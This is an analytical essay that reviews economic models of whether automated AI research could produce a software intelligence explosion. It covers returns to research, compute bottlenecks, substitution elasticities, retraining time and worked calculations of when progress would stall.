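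They also check whether the conclusion holds without the uncertain conversion of capability into extra copies. Starting again from 1.4, they reduce r to about 1 because running efficiency improves less than training efficiency. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for methods such as distillation and storing a model's numbers at lower precision, and conclude that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1. But they leave out the three reductions for fixed compute, fixed hardware and used-up improvements. If those apply here in the same proportions, r falls to between 0.3 and 0.6. The case for acceleration in their model therefore depends heavily on AI becoming better at research as well as cheaper to run.

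### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks that all contribute to the final result, so extra copies of an AI cannot make up for missing capability across research as a whole. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks, which includes doing them better as well as with less compute.

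Each kind of progress raises a different limit on research output. The first limit comes from the tasks that only people can do. Let h be their share of all tasks, L the human workforce, and σ the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output cannot exceed

L / h^(1/(1−σ))

At Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61, leaving 10% of tasks to people limits research output to about 370 times what they could produce alone. Halving their share to 5% raises the limit to about 2,200 times.

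The second limit is the total supply of labour, human and automated. If the number of chips is fixed, automated labour grows only when efficiency improves. When a company's AI learns to do more tasks, the company must spread the same compute across the larger set.

Research output can't exceed either limit, so the one that rises more slowly eventually sets the pace. Suppose that a 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human-only share by μ%. Progress keeps accelerating only if both of these ratios are above 1:

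- efficiency returns, r_E = λη/β
- capability returns, r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β)

The returns to software research depend on two quantities. The first is the number of times the supply of automated labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The second is the number of times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles for the same doubling of effort. A high value of one cannot make up for a low value of the other.

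### Measuring the two ratios

Tadepalli estimates r_E by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. The central estimates are 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year, which give an r_E of 1.07. A fall of only about 6% would bring r_E down to the threshold.

The 2.5-fold rate is a weighted average of four estimates. Half of the weight goes to the 3.2-fold annual improvement in the run-time efficiency of open models. The other half is split equally among the training efficiency of language models, the training efficiency of computer vision, and those improvements in language models whose value doesn't depend on the scale of training. These scale-independent improvements totalled only 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023.

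These sources give very different values of r_E, about 1.4 using only the running costs and about 0.1 using only the scale-independent improvements. The low figure excludes gains that grew with the size of training runs. Davidson and Houlden cut r from 3 to 1.7 to account for the same effect. If such gains disappeared when compute stopped growing, efficiency would fall far short of the threshold.

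Capability is harder to measure because there is no complete public list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Since 2023, the horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days.

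In the model, how much research a longer horizon automates depends on how research time divides between short and long tasks. Tadepalli estimates this from 96 software and research tasks that METR paid people to complete. Among tasks longer than four hours, doubling the length cutoff reduces the share of work in tasks above it by about 60%. Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates about 60% of the work that still requires people.

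Some of the growth in time horizons came from larger training runs, which would not happen in a loop with fixed compute. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. On these figures, software progress alone reduces the human-only share by about 69% a year, and r_C is 3.45, which is above 1.

That margin is less secure than it looks. Only 15 of the 96 METR tasks take longer than four hours, and the longest took people 18.5 hours, whereas much of the research that AI can't yet do takes weeks or months. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring. Fitting the pattern only to tasks of more than one hour lowers r_C to about 1.4, as does assuming that tasks cannot replace one another at all (σ = 0). Both changes together lower it to about 0.5.

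### What the simulation finds

Tadepalli combined these uncertainties by drawing 200,000 sets of values for the six inputs: efficiency growth, staff growth, time-horizon growth, the share due to software, the pattern of task lengths, and the elasticity of substitution.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
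| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. Efficiency returns exceed their threshold in 56% of simulations and capability returns exceed theirs in 85%, so anyone who considers only one condition will overestimate the chance of sustained acceleration.

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency is the lower of the two ratios in 80% of simulations.

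Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the variance in whether both conditions hold. The other five inputs together account for 24%, and interactions between them and efficiency progress account for the remaining 31%. Sustained acceleration never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85% of the fastest fifth. A company could narrow this uncertainty considerably by measuring how quickly its own costs fall at a fixed level of performance.

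The growth of research input may matter more than its 11% share of the variance suggests. Tadepalli considers rates from 1.9-fold to about 3.2-fold a year, which cover staff at leading companies and an allowance for experimental compute. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year. Since companies build on one another's ideas, the sector-wide figure may be the right one to use, and it would raise r_E above 4. The periods also differ, since the staff figures begin in late 2022 while three of the four efficiency estimates cover roughly the decade from 2012.

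### How each failure slows progress

When efficiency improves too slowly, AI can do almost every research task, but the company can't run enough of it. Efficiency gains still enlarge the automated workforce, but not by enough to keep up as new ideas get harder to find, so progress slows. Requests to run AI researchers would exceed the available chips, while fewer and fewer tasks would require human researchers. Buying more chips would speed up research directly, so this kind of stall could end when new data centres opened.

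When capability improves too slowly, AI labour is plentiful but people remain essential. Economists call this the Baumol effect. As some tasks become much more productive, those that do not improve take up a growing share of total cost. A company's AI might write and run thousands of experiments a day while a few senior researchers struggle to decide which results to pursue. Extra chips would help little. Progress would speed up if the company hired more people who could make those decisions, or if a new model learned to make them.

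Someone monitoring a slowdown could learn a good deal from whether chips or people were in short supply. A shortage of chips would suggest that growth in compute could restart rapid progress, and a shortage of people would suggest that a single advance in capability might. If both were scarce and one shortage were relieved, the other would soon limit progress.

Tadepalli's model applies to the approach to full automation rather than its aftermath, because in it some tasks always remain for people. If AI could do every task, the capability condition would no longer apply and r_E would serve as r. The model also treats AI that surpasses the best people at a task, such as choosing research directions, as merely more efficient at it. It therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which is prominent in some other forecasts.

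The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. Its largest omission, which works in the opposite direction, is the compute needed for experiments and for training new models. A shortage of either could stop the loop even if both conditions held. A simple correction for a fixed supply of experimental compute puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r below 1.

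## Testing whether a fixed supply of compute stops the loop

AI researchers have to test a new algorithm to find out whether it works, and tests use compute. Suppose a company runs a thousand AI researchers, and better software lets it run a million on the same chips. Each researcher now has a thousandth of the experimental compute it had before. Most may spend their time waiting for results, so the million may progress little faster than the thousand did.

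The company could use the cluster better, for example by dropping poor ideas sooner. But once it was running the best possible experiments, each new idea would take more experiments to find than the last, and progress would slow. Tom Davidson, who argues against this view in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), calls it the best objection to a software intelligence explosion.

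### How easily labour replaces compute

The strength of the objection depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company minimising the cost of a given amount of research uses σ% more compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other.

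With equal weight on compute C and labour L, the standard formula for research input R is

R = (½·C^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 this becomes R = L^½ · C^½, the version that Davidson and Houlden use. The table shows what happens when a laboratory starts with one unit of each input and adds labour but no compute.

| σ | Relationship | Research input with 1,000× labour | With 1,000,000× labour | Ceiling |
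|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perfect complements | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Strong complements | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | Complements | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 1 | Intermediate case | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | Substitutes | 266 | about 250,000 | None |

A million researchers supply only 15% more research input than a thousand do if the elasticity is 0.71, but 32 times as much in the intermediate case.

### What AI companies' spending suggests

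Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data covered staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, so how far the companies shifted towards compute shows how readily one replaces the other. Each 1% rise in wages relative to compute prices was associated with about 2.6% more compute per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

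But researchers may need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, and those experiments need more compute as the models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version, in which the inputs are labour and the number of near-frontier experiments, measured as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ can't be negative in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

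The results diverge because compute got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as its price fell, which is how buyers treat a substitute. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, but companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as buyers do with something they can't replace.

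The near-zero estimate has a weak basis. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data, so the estimate depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices at a given level of training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over the decade. Even the 2024 ratio is in doubt, since OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs, according to a later estimate.

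The high estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold. Allowing for the size of training runs should have left the estimate roughly unchanged if compute were the right input, but it did not. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

### From an elasticity to a stall point

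When σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute eventually caps research input. Progress could then keep accelerating only if past discoveries made new ones so much easier that even a fixed human workforce would set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. A loop that can't keep accelerating may still produce large gains, and planners need to know how large.

The growth model gives an upper bound. With equal weights, unlimited labour can multiply research input by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)). The pace of progress depends on research input raised to the power λ, the exponent that reflects duplicated work. Each software doubling then divides the pace by 2^β as ideas get harder to find. The pace therefore falls back to its old level after at most

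n = (λ/β) · σ/(1−σ)

software doublings. Davidson and Houlden's values of 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β make the first factor 2.4.

| σ | Ceiling on research input | Ceiling on pace | Latest possible stall, in software doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 1.5× | 2 |
| 0.71 | 6× | 2.8× | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32× | 8× | 12 |
| 0.89 | 325× | 32× | 20 |
| 0.95 | 520,000× | 2,700× | 46 |

An early stall, after 15 doublings, requires an elasticity of at least 0.86. A middle stall requires 0.95 and a late stall 0.97. These figures are generous because they assume unlimited labour from the first day and ignore the limits of software. Giving compute two-thirds of the weight instead of half would cut the number of doublings before each stall in the table by about 40%.

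If Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate of the elasticity is right, extra AI labour adds nothing and the loop never speeds up. If their estimate of 2.58 is right, compute sets no ceiling, and r rises from 1.2 towards 2.4 as labour takes over from compute. The stall would then depend on how quickly returns fall as software nears its effective limits. A planner cannot tell from the data which of these to expect. Whitfill and Wu's standard errors are all 0.1 or more, too large to distinguish an elasticity of 0.86, at which the loop at best stalls early, from an elasticity of 1, at which compute sets no ceiling.

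### A threefold cut in returns

A fixed supply of compute can stop the acceleration even if it puts no ceiling on research output. Ho and Whitfill assume the intermediate case, in which the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 1. They give compute a weight of two-thirds, the middle of a range from 59% to 75%, which leaves one-third for labour. If labour grows and compute doesn't, only a third of the measured returns remain.

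Their central estimates of r then fall from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision, from 1.58 to 0.53 for reinforcement learning and from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models. The estimate based on OpenAI's own staff and compute falls from 0.96 to 0.32. With the lowest compute share in their range, 59%, all four would still be below 1, although the upper estimate for language models would be just above it. An r of about 0.6 is low enough to produce the early stall.

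Davidson and Houlden, by contrast, reduce r by only a quarter to allow for fixed experimental compute. They also count each doubling of training efficiency as two software doublings. Doubling Ho and Whitfill's corrected figures on that basis would give a range of 0.64 to 1.26, which again includes values on both sides of the threshold.

Ho and Whitfill think that further analysis of historical data will add little, and propose experiments instead:

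- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improves the software.
- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.
- Measure how much software progress comes from better data, by changing the data and the algorithms separately.

They warn that testing algorithms at full scale takes enough compute for a leading training run, which few organisations have.

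Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising labour as well as compute, using AI labour as a cheaper stand-in for people. They say it would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But managers' guesses are hardly precise enough for this survey to distinguish between the relevant values of σ. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research input by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 46% if it is 2. With 100 times the labour, research input would rise 2-fold, 10-fold and 30-fold respectively. A company could afford such a large increase only with AI labour, so it could run a useful version of the experiment by varying how many AI agents work with a fixed allotment of chips.

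### Getting more from each experiment

Economists' estimates of σ for other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87, according to Davidson. Epoch AI has cited an estimate of about 0.7, from US manufacturing, to argue that a loop with fixed compute would stall before software became ten times more efficient. By the formula above, the loop would stall within 16 doublings even at the highest of these estimates.

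Davidson thinks the elasticity is higher in AI research. The industrial estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas in the loop it would grow by orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. They tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whichever input has become plentiful, and fast-thinking AIs might reorganise a laboratory in weeks. These are good reasons not to apply the industrial figure of 0.7 to AI, but they don't establish that the right number is close to 1, so Davidson's argument depends on what AI researchers could do with a fixed set of chips.

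Researchers could test ideas in small training runs and extrapolate the results. Whitfill and Wu's model allows for extrapolation, but it affects the outcome only if AI researchers get better at it than people are now. If they learned to get the same information from experiments a tenth of the size, the ceiling on research input would rise tenfold and the latest possible stall would come about eight doublings later. At an elasticity of 0.71, one such improvement would move the latest possible stall from 6 doublings to 14, close to the early stall. Reaching the middle stall would take more than five successive improvements of that size.

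There is some evidence that small experiments can produce many useful innovations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute that the original researchers used for each. About half took no more compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half needed no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter took almost no compute because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and could be checked without a full training run.

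These figures leave out failed experiments, most of the later work that confirmed the ideas at larger scale, and the leading companies' unpublished methods. The compute used for innovations that needed a substantial amount has grown about 2.5-fold a year, which suggests that discoveries that need little compute are running out or that researchers use whatever compute they have. Barnett expects researchers with less compute to run smaller tests and stop unpromising ones earlier, so past use overstates how much compute they need.

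Better choice of experiments could also help. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times faster. That is slightly more than unlimited labour of any quality could achieve if the elasticity were 0.71, so either the researchers are too optimistic or the elasticity is higher. Eight guesses are weak evidence, and the gain from choosing well is finite. If researchers now learn something from one experiment in twenty, perfect choice could reduce the number of experiments they need by at most a factor of twenty, enough for about ten more doublings.

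Davidson's most important reply is that software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same compute. If those are the experiments that matter, both inputs grow together, the ceiling disappears at any value of σ, and r rises to 2.4 using Davidson and Houlden's values.

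A sceptic can answer that experiments at last year's level of capability may teach little about next year's models. The useful experiments may be those that each use, say, 1% of the company's compute, and better software doesn't increase the number of these a company can run. Davidson points out that this number has already fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet progress did not slow.

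This history is strong evidence against perfect complements, since a falling number of essential experiments should have slowed progress no matter how many researchers companies hired. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7, because research labour also grew and could have offset the shortage of experiments. Growth in compute may also have raised the measured rate of software progress directly by making existing algorithms more valuable.

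Davidson estimates that σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, and concludes that compute probably won't stop the loop in its early stages. The lower end of that range supports the conclusion less well. With a thousand times more labour, an elasticity of 0.83 gives only a third of the research input that an elasticity of 1 would. At 0.83, the ceiling on pace after allowing for duplicated work would be eightfold, which is no more than the initial speed-up that Davidson and Houlden assume. Davidson instead applies the ceiling of 32 to the pace itself, with no further penalty for duplication, and on that reading the latest stall moves from 12 doublings to 20.

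Davidson's overall estimate is a 10–40% chance that effective training compute grows by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. That growth is about 33 software doublings, which falls between the early and middle stalls. Davidson is a leading critic of the objection, but still thinks it more likely than not that the loop falls short of this growth.

### Gains that appear only at scale

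Small experiments can mislead researchers if an algorithm's advantage grows with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reconstructs a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Replacing LSTMs with an early form of the transformer gave a 352-fold gain, and a better balance between model size and training data gave another 3.7-fold gain. Both gains depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total, measured in doublings. The many improvements that help equally at every scale contributed less than a tenfold gain.

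The measured rate of progress also depends on which older design serves as the baseline. When a series of modern transformers uses the same algorithms but ever more compute, its efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over a basic transformer doesn't grow.

With compute fixed, existing algorithms would stop becoming more valuable, and researchers would struggle to recognise new ones whose advantage appears only in runs larger than they can run on their chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a model in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability until A reaches T. After that, the company needs more chips to make further progress, however many AI researchers it employs.

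The transformer's history is more encouraging. Its inventors trained all their models on a single eight-chip machine that, by Barnett's figures, had less than a tenth of the computing capacity of one H100. They needed very little hardware to find an extremely valuable algorithm, although the full size of its advantage emerged only when others scaled it up.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. A company with a fixed supply would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as some academic laboratories already do. No one knows whether enough of these algorithms exist.

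The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and the results were extrapolated to far larger training runs. The experiments did not test improvements in data, and the reconstruction stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 for r already includes a large reduction for fixed hardware, so subtracting scale-dependent gains from it would count the same effect twice.

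### The time it takes to retrain

Even with enough compute for experiments, a company has to build its discoveries into a model before that model can use them. Training a leading system from scratch took about three months in early 2025, according to Forethought's companion note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If training every generation took that long, it would soon account for most of the time between generations.

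But a company can use better software to shorten training. When efficiency doubles, it can train an equally capable model with half the compute, and so in half the time, instead of training a better one. In the note's starting case, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Halving training time to match that pace takes one more doubling, for a total of six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an aggressive case, where one software doubling would otherwise double the pace, the extra doubling raises the total to two and delays the loop much more.

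The note also simulates a sudden start, in which training runs are still long when AI research becomes fully automated and software is already improving about ten times faster than in early 2025. In one case, without retraining, software would reach infinity in the model after 5 months. With retraining, it takes 16 months if the first training run lasts 100 days and 10 months if it lasts 30. So the delay depends heavily on whether companies shorten their training runs before full automation. It also depends on whether they can spread training over enough chips to finish sooner, as the note assumes they can.

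Davidson and Houlden tested a variant of their model that allows for retraining, and it barely changed their results. The calculated effect is also small in their central case, because progress accelerates so gradually. At an r of 1.2, the pace doubles only after about 20 software doublings, and retraining would raise that to 21.

Retraining therefore affects when a stall happens more than how many doublings come before it. It also does not delay improvements to an existing model, such as better tools, more efficient ways of running it and some kinds of fine-tuning. A company could start using these within days, while the next full training run was still under way.

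## Calculating how many doublings occur and how fast

Davidson and Houlden's model takes four numbers, calculates how long each software doubling lasts, and adds up the doublings. It assumes that compute stays fixed and that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly 1, so scarce experiments never cap research progress. It also assumes that the company never pauses to let people understand its new systems, test their safety or assess legal risk. Any such pauses would add to the times calculated below.

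### The four inputs

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up, f | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research at full automation, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to effective limits, in years of AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Parallel-labour exponent, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The speed-up is relative to the pace of software progress between 2020 and 2024. For the distance to effective limits, every value in the range is equally likely. For the other inputs, intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio are equally likely, so f is as likely to fall between 2 and 8 as between 8 and 32.

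The median for p is based on a 0.6 exponent for duplicated work, for which Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence, and a 0.5 weight for labour, which they assume.

### Estimating the initial speed-up

The size of f depends on how full automation is defined. Davidson and Houlden define it as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Full automation would come earlier and bring a smaller jump under a weaker definition, while a much stronger one would mean that a large part of the acceleration had happened before the model starts.

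They collect several estimates for AI at about this level:

- Five AI researchers, asked directly, expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5. If software supplies half of progress, software would have to improve 10 times faster.
- The same researchers gave higher answers when asked about each source of speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments. Those answers imply 28 times.
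- Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, thought they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. With some further assumptions, this implies 21 times.
- The *AI 2027* team also added up specific gains, such as better choice of experiments. They got 5 times for an AI that matches the best human coders and 417 times for one that matches the best researchers at everything.
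- The growth model itself gives 15 times. Thirty times as many researchers raise the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thirtyfold faster thinking raises it by 30^0.5, or 5.5.

Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, below nearly all of these estimates, because earlier AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements. That seems sensible, since the estimates are weaker than their number suggests. Two come from the same five people, and the figure of 15 relies on the elasticity of 1 and on the same guesses for duplicated work and the weight of labour that go into p.

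### Estimating the distance to effective limits

Davidson and Houlden use human learning as a milestone on the way to the limits. They estimate that 30 years of human learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, and assume that training the first AI to automate all AI research will take about 10²⁸. If that AI does as much research per unit of compute as a human expert, its training is four orders of magnitude less efficient than a person's. They widen this estimate to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

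They then estimate how far human learning itself is from the best possible.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain-sized network | 10–100,000× |
| More time spent on relevant data | At least 3–10× |
| Better data | 3–300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× |
| Combining the traits that make some people more able | 3–10× |
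| Better learning algorithms | 3–30× |
| Direct sharing of information between copies | 3–10× |

The largest entry comes from a rule for training language models, which calls for about 20 pieces of data per parameter. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, but if it takes in one piece of data a second, it gets only about a billion in 30 years. If the rule applied to brains, a network trained with the recommended ratio of data to parameters could match the brain's performance using 4.5 orders of magnitude less training compute. However, brains may follow a quite different rule.

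Multiplying the low estimates gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and the high ones give 14, which Davidson and Houlden reduce to 10 because some gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning brings the range to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. At a tenfold gain in effective compute per year, that equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress.

This is the least certain of the four inputs. One critic, commenting on Davidson and Houlden's post on the forum LessWrong, asked why better learning algorithms should give a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. Davidson replied that the figures were guesses by people with relevant expertise, and agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation's range.

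The researcher Lukas Finnveden also thought the top of the range could be too low. The published sum of the high estimates was originally 12, which Finnveden pointed out should be 14. Davidson corrected the sum but kept the reduced figure of 10.

They also disagreed about the historical evidence. The paper says the limits may be too generous, because the largest well-measured gain in training efficiency is about two orders of magnitude, for models as good as GPT-2. But that figure measures the reduction in compute needed to reach an old level of capability, and there may be less room to reduce that compute than to get more capability from the same amount. Davidson accepted that this weakens the case against distant limits.

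Finnveden's example was the cost of transistors, which fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that transistors started far behind what evolution had achieved. Davidson roughly calculated that the brain's energy efficiency is only about six orders of magnitude from the limit for conventional computing. But energy efficiency is different from learning efficiency, so neither comparison is much evidence of where the limits of software lie.

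### Turning the inputs into doublings

The calculation repeats two steps. Let D be the length of the current software doubling and N the number of doublings between full automation and the effective limits. After each doubling:

next D = D × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

next r = r − (starting r)/N

The first doubling takes three months divided by f, and r reaches zero at the limits.

We first have to convert the distance to the limits from years into doublings. A note in Davidson and Houlden's paper gives a rate of four doublings of effective compute a year. Read literally, this puts the median limit 44 doublings away. But in the summary statistics, one year of total AI progress equals eight software doublings, which would put the limit 88 doublings away.

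The published results rule out an N of four per year and fit eight. If N were four, even the most distant limits would be 64 software doublings away, which is eight years of progress. No simulation could then produce ten years of progress, but 18% of them do so within a single year. Finnveden's runs of Davidson and Houlden's online tool also fit eight per year. With r raised to 3.6, about 60% of runs reached ten years of progress within a year, which matches the 60% of the range for the limits that lies beyond ten years.

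With the other inputs at their medians, choosing an N of 88 puts the stall after 48 doublings, while choosing 44 puts it after 29. Rounding causes a smaller problem. Converting eleven orders of magnitude of training efficiency directly, at two software doublings per doubling of efficiency, gives 73 software doublings rather than 88, which would put the stall after about 42.

### Two rules

A forecaster can use the two rules below to get some of the answers without running the calculation. The rules are not in the paper, but they follow from its equations.

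Suppose that r is constant and below 1. Each doubling is then 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. The first is f times shorter than the old doubling time, so progress stalls when the doublings have become f times longer. This takes

n = log₂(f) / (p(1/r − 1))

software doublings.

The other rule covers a loop that accelerates at first. With a ceiling N doublings away, r falls to 1, and acceleration ends, after

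n = N(1 − 1/r)

doublings, where r is the starting value. Neither f nor p affects this number. They affect how fast software is improving at the peak, and therefore how much later the stall comes.

No equally simple formula gives the stall itself when there is a ceiling. If r falls smoothly rather than in steps, the stall comes at the value of n that satisfies

(N/r) · ln(N/(N − n)) − n = log₂(f)/p

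which a spreadsheet can solve by trial and error.

### The early stall

If f = 8, p = 0.3 and r is a constant 0.6, then log₂(8) is 3 and 0.3 × (1/0.6 − 1) is 0.2, so the stall comes after 3/0.2 = 15 doublings. The 15 doublings take 17.7 months in total.

The company completes nearly 13 doublings in the first year, which equals 1.6 years of total AI progress at the earlier pace. Software alone has therefore advanced AI somewhat faster than software and chips together used to, even though the self-improvement loop has been slowing since the first day.

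Raising the initial speed-up, f, from 2 to 32 increases the number of doublings before the stall from 5 to 25, but increases the time only from 10 months to 19. Someone who expects r to be well below 1 can therefore be fairly confident, without knowing f, that the fast period will last less than two years.

The number of doublings is very sensitive to r near the threshold. An r of 0.8 gives 40 doublings, and an r of 0.9 gives 90. In practice, r would also fall as software improved, so the stall would come sooner. With the median ceiling of 88, the run that starts at an r of 0.6 stalls after about 13 doublings instead of 15, and one that starts at 0.8 stalls after about 22 instead of 40.

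### The middle stall

With every input at its median, r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 88 doublings away. Acceleration should end after 88 × (1 − 1/1.2), or about 15 doublings. The full calculation gives the following path.

| Doublings completed | Months since full automation | r | Length of next doubling | Pace relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11 days | 8× |
| 15 | 4.7 | 1.00 | 9 days | 10.7× |
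| 24 | 7.3 | 0.87 | 10 days | 9.5× |
| 35 | 11.7 | 0.72 | 17 days | 5.4× |
| 48 | 26 | 0.55 | 79 days | 1.2× |
| 49 | 29 | 0.53 | 94 days | 0.97× |

The pace falls back to its old level after 49 doublings and 29 months. If r declines smoothly instead of dropping once per doubling, this happens after 48 doublings and 30 months.

The acceleration contributes little, since even at its peak, software improves only a third faster than it did on the first day. Most of the speed comes from the initial jump, and r stays close enough to 1 to keep the pace high for about a year. About 35 of the doublings, or 4.4 years of AI progress, come in that year. The last 13 before the stall take another year and a half.

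Here f has the opposite of its effect in the early case. Raising f from 2 to 32 moves the stall only from 38 doublings to 55, but shortens the time needed from about four and a half years to about 17 months.

At the stall, software is still 40 doublings short of its effective limits. With fixed compute, reaching them would take extremely long because progress keeps slowing after the stall. The 60th doubling alone would take 33 months. New chips would change this, because once r has fallen to 0.5, each doubling of compute eventually brings one further doubling of software, as Davidson points out in the comments on Davidson and Houlden's post.

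### The late stall

The median assumptions come nowhere near 80 doublings. To stall that late, a loop needs better returns, more distant limits, or both.

If r is 1.4 and the limits are 16 years of AI progress away, the ceiling is 128 doublings away. Progress accelerates for the first 37 doublings, at which point software is doubling every three days, 28 times faster than before full automation. The company completes about 67 doublings in the first year, equivalent to more than eight years of AI progress. Progress stalls after 80 or 81 doublings, a little over two years after full automation.

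Returns of 2.4 with the median limits would also produce about 80 doublings, but in only seven or eight months, with software doubling every five hours at the peak. The calculation includes no minimum time for testing an idea, training a model on it and putting that model to work, and it is hard to see how a company could do all of that in five hours. That many doublings may still be possible, but a timeline of seven or eight months is not credible.

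| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| r at full automation | 0.6, constant | 1.2, falling | 1.4, falling |
| Doublings to effective limits | Not used | 88 | 128 |
| Fastest pace, relative to before | 8× | 10.7× | 28× |
| Doublings in the first year | 13 | 35 | 67 |
| Doublings before the stall | 15 | 48 | 80 |
| Months before the stall | 18 | 30 | 27 |

The middle and late stalls happen at almost the same time, even though AI makes four more years' worth of progress before the late one. So the date of a stall is a poor guide to how capable AI will be at that point.

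### How the stall depends on returns and limits

The next table gives the number of doublings before the stall for other combinations of r and the limits, with f at 8 and p at 0.3. In every case, r falls smoothly to zero at the limits.

| r at full automation | Limits 6 years away | Limits 11 years away | Limits 16 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| 1.0 | 25 | 36 | 44 |
| 1.2 | 31 | 48 | 64 |
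| 2.4 | 45 | 81 | 116 |

The limits determine almost everything if r is 2.4 but hardly matter to a planner if r is 0.6. Guesswork about the limits is therefore a serious problem when estimating the chance of a late stall, but a minor one when preparing for an early stall.

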